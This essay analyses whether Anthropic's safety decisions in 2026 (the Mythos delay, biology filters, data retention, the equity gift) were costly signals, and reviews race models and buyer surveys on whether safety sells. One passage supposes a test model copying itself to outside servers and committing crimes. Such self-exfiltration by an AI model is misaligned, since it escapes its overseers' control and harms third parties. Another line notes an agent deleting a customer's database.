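In a reply to Nathan Calvin in October 2026, Amodei offered a different kind of evidence, a list of things Anthropic had done for safety over the past year that he said were very costly commercially. His argument relies on the idea of a costly signal, an act that is credible evidence of a commitment because someone without the commitment would not find it worth doing. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with a model in which able job applicants show their ability by getting an education that less able applicants find too costly.

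For a company, the cost that matters is what remains after subtracting whatever the precaution earns. Let *c* be the profit a precaution gives up, *b* the private benefit it brings back through goodwill, easier hiring or fewer lawsuits, and *v* the value that the managers themselves put on safety, in money. They will take the precaution if

b + v > c

Managers who care nothing for safety have a *v* of zero, so they will take a precaution only when *b* is larger than *c*. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million in profit. If it brings back $600 million, a cynical company would take it too, so an observer learns nothing about sincerity. If it brings back $200 million, only managers who value the added safety at more than $300 million would take it.

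Both amounts are what the managers expected when they decided. A delay that ended up costing little can still be good evidence of sincerity if the managers had reason to fear it would be ruinous.

A precaution's benefit to outsiders is an externality, meaning that it goes to people who aren't part of the sale and isn't reflected in the price, and it adds nothing to *b*. The most informative items on a list like Amodei's are therefore those that benefited outsiders a great deal and the company little.

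### The delay of the Mythos models

Mythos is Anthropic's name for a class of models more capable than those it sold at the start of 2026. Amodei's list includes the decision to hold them back from February to June. The models are very good at finding flaws in software, and SiliconANGLE describes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April, as the first language model able to find large numbers of severe vulnerabilities automatically. The delay gave software makers time to repair flaws before attackers could use such a model to look for them, which benefited millions of people who have never paid Anthropic.

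The revenue that Anthropic gave up depends on how much it would have sold, so any estimate needs assumptions. The starting point is what it earned during the delay. Particle News put its run-rate revenue at roughly $14 billion in February and $47 billion by the start of June. If growth between those dates was steady in percentage terms, the average run-rate was

(47 − 14) ÷ ln(47 ÷ 14) = about $27.2 billion a year

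Four months is a third of a year, so Anthropic earned about $9.1 billion while it held the models back.

The estimate then needs three more inputs: how much extra demand the models would have brought, what share of that demand Anthropic had enough computing power to serve, and how long sales took to catch up after the models were released. The share matters because Particle News also reported that demand had strained Anthropic's supply. Sales may not catch up right away, because a customer who signs with a rival in March may not come back in June. The values in the table are invented.

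| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra demand | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of it that Anthropic could serve | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Time to catch up after release | none | 3 months | 6 months |
| Revenue lost during the delay | $0.5 billion | $1.7 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Revenue lost afterwards | none | $1.1 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Total | $0.5 billion | $2.8 billion | $10.4 billion |

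In the middle column, the loss during the delay is $9.1 billion × 0.25 × 0.75, or $1.7 billion. At release, sales are running $8.8 billion a year ($47 billion × 0.25 × 0.75) below what they could have been. If that gap closes evenly over three months, it averages half that, or $4.4 billion a year, so the loss over those three months is $1.1 billion.

The delay cost Anthropic between 1% and 31% of its $33.3 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Even the middle case, about 8%, would be a serious sacrifice.

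The sales figures suggest that the loss was in the lower half of the range. Run-rate revenue more than tripled during the delay, and growth slowed in the months after it ended. If customers had badly wanted Mythos-class models, revenue should have jumped when they were released. The comparison is imperfect because prices also fell after June and rivals improved. Anthropic may also have sold some access to Mythos Preview from April, which would make the loss even smaller.

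A purely commercial company might have delayed too. A model that helped criminals break into hospitals would bring lawsuits and angry regulators. When computing power is scarce, launching a model that needs a lot of it can mean turning away existing customers. Holding back a model gives up sales, but it need not slow the company's research, because staff can still use the model. In August, Anthropic's staff were heavily using Model 2, an unreleased successor to Mythos 5, to write software and generate training data. The Next Web notes that the model had not been through the full set of pre-release tests.

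These motives make the delay less impressive but don't fully explain it, and it is still the best costly signal on the list. A delay during a company's fastest-growing months is almost certain to lose sales, while a hack might never lead to a lawsuit.

### The rest of the list

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results in uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with dangerous biological work, and had blocked possible attempts to use Claude for bioweapons. Anthropic's biology filters also turn away some legitimate researchers, and rivals have advertised looser limits on biology, which suggests that strict limits lose customers. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what percentage of sales the filters cost, but even 1% would have been about $330 million over nine months.

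The benefit of the bioweapon filters goes almost entirely to the public. Anthropic would suffer badly if someone used Claude to start an epidemic, but its losses would be tiny next to everyone else's, so self-interest alone would justify much weaker filters than the danger does. The filters are therefore another good signal of the company's caution. However, The Next Web found that Anthropic had run 133 million chats by contractors with the filters off, which is hard to reconcile with that caution. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and Anthropic knows more about them, so the danger was presumably lower, but one might expect a company that regards the threat as very serious to make fewer exceptions.

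Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. When it tightened this rule in September 2025, one of its executives told the Financial Times that the cost would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A cost of $200 million to $300 million would have been 4–7% of its revenue that year, which was about $4.6 billion. The cost has probably grown since then because Anthropic's sales have grown.

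It is less clear that the refusal is a safety measure. Amodei argues that powerful AI in the hands of an authoritarian state is itself a grave danger, but people who think an arms race is the greater danger may think the policy makes things worse. The refusal also has commercial benefits, since it pleases many politicians in Washington and makes it harder for Chinese developers to train their own models on Claude's answers. OpenAI and other American companies gain nothing from it directly, but Chinese AI companies gain customers who would have bought Claude.

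Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law, cost it hardly any revenue. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and Anthropic was already publishing much of this. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger law than the one that passed, at a time when AI regulation was very unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous for the company. This counts against the cynical view that Anthropic was helping to impose its own habits on its competitors.

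Anthropic warned investors of that danger in its S-1, writing that its positions on safety may bring political backlash. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon and Amodei's own reputation among the other risks disclosed, beside "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". By then the US government had already labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the Pentagon had ended its contracts with the company. Without those events the warning would deserve little weight, because companies have good reason to put every conceivable danger into an S-1. Shareholders can sue over a risk that was omitted, but rarely over one that never materialised.

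The most expensive item on the list is the gift of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of all its shares, the gift was worth $60 billion to $82 billion at the price on 4 December, depending on which shares one counts. A cynical motive doesn't easily explain a gift that large, although goodwill is especially useful to a company about to list its shares. The gift benefits whoever receives the fund's money, and Anthropic's other shareholders pay for it through smaller stakes.

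But the gift has little to do with caution. It can make models safer only if the fund spends the money on safety, and it does not slow the company down. A rival would therefore be no more careful for having copied it.

Mowshowitz accepts that the items on the list came at substantial cost and doesn't regard any of them as a sinister scheme. But he thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, in ways that are not always obvious to the public. If so, the company had less choice than the list implies, and those items are weaker evidence of its values.

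### A safety rule that put buyers off

When Anthropic first sold Fable, the family that includes the strongest Claude models on general sale, it kept copies of customers' prompts and the models' answers, even for businesses that normally insist on keeping such data to themselves. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses the problem in the S-1, and he counts it among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter. This is one of the more revealing costs, though his summary of the list omits it.

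The retention rule was mainly a safety measure. A person planning a cyberattack can split the work into many requests that each look harmless, and stored records help the company notice the pattern. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* linked the rule's replacement, announced in September, to the same worry about criminals using Fable for cyberattacks. A company that cared only about sales would be unlikely to choose a policy that drove away banks and hospitals with strict rules on confidential data.

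Data retention probably cost Anthropic a modest amount of revenue. The company's revenue grew by $1.4 billion less in the third quarter than in the second, and lower prices and discounts account for about $600 million of the difference. If revenue could have grown as much in the third quarter as it did in the second, all the other causes, including data retention, together cost about $800 million.

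Under the new system, automated monitoring runs on the customer's own cloud service. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that by late November business customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers. A supporter can say that Anthropic found a way to get the same protection with less burden, which a race to the top needs because rivals are more likely to copy a less burdensome precaution. A critic can reply that Anthropic weakened a safeguard when customers complained. Deciding between these views requires knowing whether the new monitoring catches as much misuse as the old records did, and only Anthropic can measure that.

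### Whether small costs prove anything

Critics can object that Anthropic made all these sacrifices while growing faster than almost any company in history, so the sacrifices must have been small enough to survive. A firm that gives up 8% of its revenue while its sales triple has shown that it will be careful when it can still grow, but not what it would do if a precaution threatened its place at the frontier. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will not take the largest precaution, slowing the improvement of its models, unless the rest of the industry does too.

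The objection casts more doubt on Anthropic's sincerity than on its influence. If the aim is to convince rivals that they can be cautious without losing much business, it helps that Anthropic lost little. But rivals learn only about the precautions Anthropic actually took. They can conclude that a four-month delay or a strict biology filter won't ruin them, but they have no example of a leading company that stopped for a year and recovered.

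Anthropic's defenders reply that many small costs add up, both in money and as evidence of sincerity. Suppose each of five decisions is 1.5 times as likely from a sincere company as from a cynical one. Someone who began with even odds that Anthropic was sincere would move to 60% after one decision. After all five, if they are independent, the odds would be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is 88%.

However, the five decisions are not independent. A cynical company that had made safety its brand would have a reason to make all of them. In the extreme case they count as a single piece of evidence, which leaves the probability at 60%. Amodei also chose which decisions to list, and a fair calculation would have to include the ones Calvin chose. The reply works best for decisions that a safety brand doesn't explain, such as the data-retention rule, which annoyed the business customers that a safety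 brand is supposed to attract.

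## When profit rewards safety and when it does not

Anthropic's rule about keeping customers' prompts put buyers off because it mostly protected other people, the possible victims of cyberattacks. By contrast, the crash tests that Daniela Amodei compared to AI safety tests help to sell cars because the buyer will be riding in the car. Carmakers find it harder to charge buyers for a bonnet that does less damage to pedestrians, and they fit one largely because regulators ask for it.

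### Who gets hurt

Economists who study accidents make the same distinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates product accidents, which hurt customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt third parties. A company's AI coding agent causes a product accident if it introduces a bug that shuts down a client's main system. If a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits crimes there, that is a non-product accident, because the victims are not the company's customers.

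Markets discipline the makers of faulty products fairly well, even if nobody sues, because customers who expect to be harmed pay less or go elsewhere. But customers have to be able to see the danger. Trout's review of the literature found that the less buyers can tell about a product's safety, the further companies tend to fall short of the right amount of care. Competition can also hurt safety when companies have to pay for safety research up front, because each company has fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

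Third parties aren't customers who can take their business elsewhere, so they depend mainly on the law. Lawsuits can take no more from a company than it owns, a limit that matters mainly in catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. For some 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. Anthropic's shareholders can lose at most the whole company, worth $1.2 trillion to $1.65 trillion on 4 December, so a 1% chance of losing it costs them no more than $12 billion to $16.5 billion. The public's loss is at least 2,000 times as large. The shareholders would also be in danger and may care very much about that, but it doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

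### A market in which safety pays

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a fairly complete economic model of the safety that customers do buy. One developer sells access to its AI model to several businesses that compete for the same consumers, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine, while the developer suffers no direct loss.

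The developer moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. It then negotiates an access fee with each business. Each business can add safety training of its own before deciding how much to sell. More training data means fewer accidents, but every batch helps less than the one before, so a business stops buying when the next batch would cost as much as it saves. The total it wants is

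k = (βbA ÷ λ)^(1/(1 + β))

λ is the price of a batch of data, and b is the accident cost per sale when the model has only its baseline training (in the last section, b was the private benefit). β measures how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates. A is the profit a business loses when its cost per sale rises by a dollar.

Competition affects the formula through A. Suppose five businesses sell similar products, with a similarity of 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1. A business whose costs rise by a dollar then loses $1.41, because some of its customers go to the others. Suppose also that each business would have accident costs of $1 million a year with the baseline training, that a batch costs $10,000, and that β is 1. The formula gives √(1.41 × 100), or 11.9 batches. The table compares this with three other amounts, and with a market of two businesses whose products have a similarity of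 only 0.2. All the inputs are invented.

| Safety training per business, in batches | Two businesses, different products | Five businesses, similar products |
|---|---|---|
| What the market produces | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Best for the industry's total profit | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Best for profit and consumers together | 12.1 | 10.9 |
| Best if accidents also cost outsiders $3 million | 21.1 | 20.5 |

The five businesses buy almost twice as much safety as would be best for them as a group. A business that cuts accidents takes much of its gain from the others, so they spend money competing for the same customers. They also buy slightly more safety than would be best for businesses and consumers together. When competition is weaker, the market provides less safety than would be best for both together.

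More competition does not always mean more safety. The table holds each business's sales constant, but in the full model every new competitor reduces the others' sales, which gives them less reason to invest. With five businesses, making products more alike reduces safety spending until the similarity reaches about 0.82, and increases it after that.

The last row of the table extends Tsoy's main measure of welfare, which omits harm that nobody pays for. An appendix adds consumers' unpaid losses, and the same method works for outsiders' losses. If accidents would cost outsiders three times what they cost each business, the best amount of safety training nearly doubles, but the businesses keep buying what they bought before.

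### How the developer gets its money back

A developer that bears none of the accident costs can still profit from safety, because a safer model is worth more to customers and the developer can charge them a higher fee. How much higher depends on the developer's bargaining power.

Suppose the developer's general-purpose data is less useful to each business than the business's own, so that each dollar the developer spends at first saves each business 50 cents, or $2.50 across five businesses. If the developer has equal bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it collects half of that, $1.25, and makes a profit. The savings shrink as data accumulates, so the developer stops at about 1.6 batches, including the baseline batch, when another dollar of spending would earn it only a dollar. Its customers would still save $2 in total from that dollar, and spending would remain worthwhile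 for the developer and its customers as a group up to 6.25 batches.

A developer that charges by usage, as Anthropic mostly does, never starts spending on safety, because it would get back only 89 cents on the first dollar. A usage fee raises the cost of every sale a business makes, so the business loses $1.41 in profit for every dollar it pays the developer and agrees to pay less.

In this example, the final products are no less safe when the developer skimps on training, because the businesses make up the difference with their own and the total stays at 11.9 batches. But the businesses pay five times for work that the developer could have done once.

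Tsoy argues in an appendix that competition between developers lowers their fees but doesn't change safety spending, as long as switching is costly for customers. That condition may not hold for Anthropic, since most of its customers in Ramp's data also pay OpenAI. A free model that anyone can download generally lowers total safety spending, because nobody makes the shared investment.

The model supports the economic logic of the advantage version, in which safety wins customers. But every company in the model already knows what safety is worth to buyers, so none of them learns anything from a rival's demonstration that safety sells. Anthropic's example would matter in such a market only if its rivals had underestimated what customers would pay for safety.

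### When companies race for a prize

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes. Its companies compete sale by sale, with no end point, whereas other models assume a large reward for reaching very powerful AI first. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that safe AI may bring some profit if customers demand it or companies fear regulation, but warns that a race can distort companies' calculations.

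*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the early model that later work builds on. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, so *e* measures how much being first matters.

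Suppose no team knows how able any team is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety a little, it gains *se* ÷ μ in extra chances of victory, where μ is the range of possible abilities. A large μ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking. The cut also adds 1 ÷ *n* in extra risk of disaster, since each of the *n* teams is equally likely to win. Setting the two equal gives

s = μ ÷ (en)

With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If being first mattered half as much, the five teams would choose 0.4. When μ is at least as large as *en*, no team has a reason to cut corners, so all of them choose full safety.

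Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams behave more dangerously when they know more about one another. With two teams and the same values, letting everyone see everyone's ability raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. The leader's safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so when *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a safety of 0.3. This gives some support to Amodei's argument for staying at the frontier, because a company with a comfortable lead has room to be careful. It loses that room if rivals get close.

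### Why the danger does not stop the race

One might expect companies to slow down if a catastrophe would destroy them too. Several recent models explain why they may not.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that in ordinary competition a cautious company can let a rival go first and profit if the rival fails, but that waiting offers no such protection if the rival's failure ruins everybody. The argument depends on the winner taking everything. That has not happened in the market so far, where Anthropic and OpenAI have both grown fast and share many customers, though their investors may expect it later.

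Faster safety research may not be enough to prevent racing either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose at each moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading company's AI advances beyond that ability. If the danger grows in proportion to the gap, constant racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as the companies can develop AI.

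Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once the number of companies passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them, because each would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway and gains nothing by letting a rival win.

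The most useful model for judging Anthropic's strategy is in Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, because it calculates what happens when one company holds back. Three companies race through the period in which AI takes over AI research. A company accepts a month's delay only if that month removes enough danger, and the minimum it demands is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here *N* = 3 is the number of companies, *r* = 0.25% is the monthly discount rate, κ = 0.075 measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π = 0.5 is the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain. The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a racing company will accept a month's delay only if it removes at least 8.25% of hazard (for small risks, about 8.25 percentage points of probability). If a single rule bound all three companies, they would accept the delay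 for 0.25%, because each would count the whole danger instead of a third of it and none could gain on the others.

The three companies finish in 18 months when they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one company adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. One company's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the rule's reduction in risk.

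These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% starting risk is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule still cuts it to 3.8%. A more serious limitation is that the companies' decisions ignore income from customers, which rules out the possibility that being safer brings in more revenue.

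Even so, Gan's results bear directly on step 4, where rivals are supposed to follow. Near the starting point, when one of *N* companies shows restraint, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company would keep without winning it. Otherwise they speed up. With two companies, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that amount, and with five, more than 15 times. When one company drops back, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But a head start over the remaining rivals also becomes more valuable, and this second effect is stronger if the prize is modest.

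Extra safety spending also lowers risk less if companies keep racing. In Gan's model, when all companies must raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they put all the rest into capability research and move faster. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall to 4% if the same safety spending came with a common limit on speed. Rivals that copied Anthropic's safety budget but kept racing would therefore get only part of the benefit.

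Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one company's influence. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they found that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, which could benefit everyone. This is the best theoretical argument for a race to the top when the danger falls on everyone. But it depends on the commitment being credible, and a policy that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient is a weak commitment. Commercial success matters to this argument only because it keeps the company important enough for rivals to care what it does.

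### An experiment on falling behind

Companies in models choose their actions by calculation. To see how people act, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were level.

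A winner who had played unsafely could lose everything. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, the average length, someone who always played unsafe against a safe opponent would collect 121.6 points. Allowing for the risk of losing them, those points were worth about 109 in the 10% group but only about 12 in the 90% group. Two players who stayed safe throughout would get 59 each.

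The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no detectable difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The findings about falling behind come from analyses the researchers devised after seeing these results, so those findings need to be replicated.

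The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. If the opponent had just played unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. Position mattered less. When both players had just chosen safe development, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn 50% into 57%. That estimate barely passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.048) and fails it when the analysis ignores players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates point the other way, with those ahead slightly more likely to play unsafe again, so the paper's title claims more than this evidence supports.

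The two patterns would affect Anthropic's rivals in opposite ways. Seeing a leader take care should make them more careful, while being behind should make them less careful. By the experiment's estimates, a player two steps behind a careful opponent was about as likely to play unsafe as one level with a reckless opponent. If people who run AI companies behave similarly, Anthropic's growth could make OpenAI or Google less careful even if they admire how Anthropic behaves, and the effect would be larger the further behind they fell.

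The experiment can't settle whether this happens. Its players risked only their own winnings, so nobody else could be hurt. Safe development was also always slower, so a player could get ahead only by taking more risks than the opponent at some point. Anthropic claims that a company can be careful and ahead at once, and the game was not designed to test that.

### Which precautions a rival would copy for profit

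Anthropic's example can spread a precaution through the market only if rivals would earn more by copying it. Who benefits from the precaution is a rough guide to whether they would.

| Precaution | Who mainly benefits | Would copying it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer invented facts and careless errors | Customers | Yes, because they notice in daily use |
| Protecting customers' data | Customers | Yes, if they can verify it |
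| Stopping criminals from hijacking a customer's AI agent | Customers and some outsiders | Usually, though some buyers see the value only after an attack |
| Strict filters on dangerous biology | Outsiders | Rarely, without a law or a serious threat of lawsuits |
| Holding back a model while others repair their software | Outsiders | Rarely, because customers want the model now |
| Sealing off tests of unreleased models | Outsiders | Only as far as it avoids scandal and legal costs |
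| Slowing the improvement of models | Everyone | No, because the company loses ground |

For the top rows, the advantage version is plausible, and rivals could learn from Anthropic's success if they had misjudged what buyers want. For the bottom rows, that success can show at most the compatibility version, which leaves rivals in the prisoner's dilemma.

Laws can make a precaution more profitable. Tsoy finds that higher fines for accidents generally lead to more safety spending, because they make the company bear losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Insurers can do something similar by charging careless companies more, according to Trout, who works for an AI insurance business and so has an interest in the idea. Neither fines nor higher premiums help much with a disaster so large that no company could pay for it, unless insurers and lawmakers act on the risk in advance.

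Some precautions that customers pay for also happen to protect outsiders. A customer may want an AI agent that reliably stays within its instructions so that it doesn't delete their database, but the same reliability makes the agent less likely to break into somebody else's computers. This overlap is the best hope for the advantage version. How far it extends is uncertain, because a model could follow everyday business instructions very well and still fail in the rare situations that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

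### Telling safety from quality

The overlap also makes the claim hard to test. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models more helpful and less likely to produce abuse. Tsoy counts this as safety training, but one could equally call it product development. If everything that makes a model more reliable counts as safety, then safety helps sales almost by definition, and every competent company was already pursuing it before Anthropic existed.

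The amount of safety work a company does is more informative than the kind. In the example with five businesses, customers' interests justify 11.9 batches of safety training, and protecting outsiders as well would justify 20.5. The tenth and twentieth batches might look the same, but the tenth pays for itself, while the company has to fund the twentieth out of profit. A company that bought all twenty could report them as a single safety budget and correctly say that its safety work had won customers.

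A rival that saw only the budget and the sales could not tell which batches had earned the money. It might copy the whole programme by mistake, which would be good for everyone else. If it experimented, it would find that it could stop after twelve batches without losing any sales.

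## How to test whether safety won the customers

Outsiders trying to explain Anthropic's sales are in the same position as that rival. Safety may be why the customers came, but there are at least four other possible reasons.

### Five explanations for the growth

One possible reason customers chose Anthropic is coding. VentureBeat (2026) credited much of the company's growth to Claude Code, its software-writing agent, and cited an estimate that the agent was writing 4% of all public contributions on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Another is that engineers liked Claude early and recommended it to everyone else. The other three are the general quality of the models, the appeal of the brand, and safety. Each explanation leads to a slightly different prediction.

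| Main cause of the growth | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Coding products | Sales take off when the coding models arrive |
| Early base among engineers | Technical companies buy first and others follow |
| Model quality | Spending moves to whichever company has the best model |
| Liking for the brand | Customers pay more for an equal product and forgive bad spells |
| Safety | Customers pay more for stronger precautions, whoever offers them |

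Several of these causes could operate at once, but the timing suggests that Anthropic's products mattered more than its reputation for safety. Anthropic has presented itself as a safety company since 2021. In Ramp's payment data, which VentureBeat quotes, the share of businesses paying Anthropic was 0.03% in June 2023 and 7.9% in April 2025, and it more than quadrupled over the following year. The company's reputation for caution changed much less over that period than its models did. Menlo Ventures (2025) dated the start of the rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and thought that Claude 4 and Claude Code had secured Anthropic's lead by May 2025.

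Safety could still have helped win customers. Buyers may start to care how careful a supplier is only once its product is good enough to consider. If so, caution would have brought in no business in 2023 and a good deal in 2026. The timing makes it unlikely that safety was the main cause, but it doesn't rule out that safety helped some buyers choose between similar products.

### Similar products at different prices

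A tie-breaker should show up when two products are about equally good. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, Kharazian judged Claude Code roughly comparable to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which was cheaper and arguably ahead on some benchmarks. Yet Anthropic had more demand than it could serve and was limiting use on every plan. In February 2026 it won about 70% of the contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* reports that Anthropic took more than 73% of first-time buyers' spending on Ramp.

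First-time buyers are a better test than customers in general, because they have no contract or carefully tuned instructions to keep them with one company. OpenAI told Axios that customers don't pay for its large business deals by credit card, and Ramp's data do miss many of the biggest companies, so the 70% best describes smaller and more technical firms.

If neither price nor performance favoured Anthropic, customers had some other reason to choose it, and Kharazian tentatively suggested that the company had become "cool". He mentioned that the singer Katy Perry and the US senator Brian Schatz had started using Claude after a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Department of Defense. He compared the choice of an AI model to the blue and green message bubbles that show who owns an iPhone, because both are as much about identity as technology.

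This explanation fits the 70% well, but so do several others, and Ramp's records would show the same payment whatever the buyer's reason. One buyer might admire Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon without knowing how it tests its models. Another might follow the advice of an engineer colleague, and a third might believe that Claude is less likely to do harm.

The case for a brand preference also combines two facts about different purchases. The 70% covers all the AI services a new customer might buy, including ordinary chat subscriptions, while the price comparison covers only coding agents. Equal benchmark scores don't prove equal quality either. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some users found Claude better at completing code in detail and Google's Gemini better at designing whole systems. A single score can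 hide such a difference, which a programmer might gladly pay for.

A reputation for safety may well have helped make the brand attractive. But it matters to a rival whether customers are rewarding the precautions or the image, because if it is the image, the cheapest response is better publicity.

### What buyers say they want

Surveys of technology buyers seem at first to support the advantage version. EY (2026), a consulting firm, found that security had become the attribute businesses value most in technology and telecoms suppliers. Quinn reports in *Vendor Security Now No. 1 Priority for Tech Buyers, Finds EY* that the study covered more than 1,500 firms and that security ranked above cost and performance. The Futurum Group found that, of 876 decision-makers choosing AI suppliers, 52% looked for expertise, 51% for good data handling and privacy, and 45% for a good price. In Jitterbit's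 *'AI Accountability' tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools*, 47% of respondents ranked "AI accountability" first, a term that covers security, guardrails and the ability to audit what a tool has done.

Two of these surveys come from firms with a commercial interest in the subject. EY advises companies on security, and Jitterbit promotes its software with the same language of accountability. More importantly, "security" here mostly means the buyer's own safety. EY attributed its result to concern about customers' data and regulatory compliance. A bank can rank security first without caring whether its AI supplier filters questions about viruses.

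In surveys, people who choose between AI models put more weight on performance. Menlo Ventures questioned 150 technical decision-makers in the summer of 2025 and concluded that they switched models for performance rather than price. It attributed Anthropic's rise to coding, to a training method that rewards answers a computer can check, and to models that use tools over many steps. Wang and colleagues at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers that spring. They found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability, partly because buyers now thought most models performed well enough. But technically advanced companies were still typically choosing Anthropic for engineering and coding.

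The firm repeated its survey in January 2026 with 100 senior executives at very large companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) attributes Anthropic's gains to its most advanced models, which 75% of its surveyed customers were using. Coding accounted for a large part of Anthropic's increased share of spending, even though the survey left out start-ups that make coding tools.

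Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI and Menlo invests in Anthropic, yet both attribute Anthropic's growth largely to coding. Their survey samples were small, and Andreessen Horowitz did not choose its respondents at random, but investors in rival companies are unlikely to share a bias towards that explanation.

Only one of the model-buyer surveys lists safety as a reason for buying, and it is old. In 2024 Menlo asked organisations why they had moved to a new model, and 46% cited "security and safety considerations", 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities (quoted in Willison 2024). Anthropic had just doubled its market share from 12% to 24%, so this is useful evidence for the advantage version. But the answer combines safety with security, the four percentages are close together, and respondents could evidently give more than one reason. Menlo attributed the switch to Claude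 3.5 Sonnet becoming the best model available.

Buyers may also consider safety important without it deciding their choice. Air passengers care a great deal about safety, but few compare airlines' accident records, because they assume that any large airline is safe enough. Business customers may think the same way about AI companies. Wang and colleagues found that about 80% of large companies were comfortable using models hosted directly by the AI companies in January 2026, up from about 40% in March 2024. They found that trust in both OpenAI and Anthropic had risen too, so a buyer who trusts both has no safety reason to prefer either.

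### What Anthropic tells buyers and investors

When Anthropic presents safety to businesses, it talks mainly about reliability. Amodei told Fortune that safety research and sales went together because "businesses value trust and reliability." In an information sheet on safety and security, Anthropic tells companies that its researchers study the inner workings of models so that AI "remains a reliable and beneficial tool for enterprises". Both statements concern the buyer's own interests, not the protection of outsiders.

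Anthropic's S-1 deserves more weight than a sales brochure because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. On the cover, Anthropic says that its status as a public benefit corporation is "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". That statement is about how the company is run, so it doesn't show why customers buy from it.

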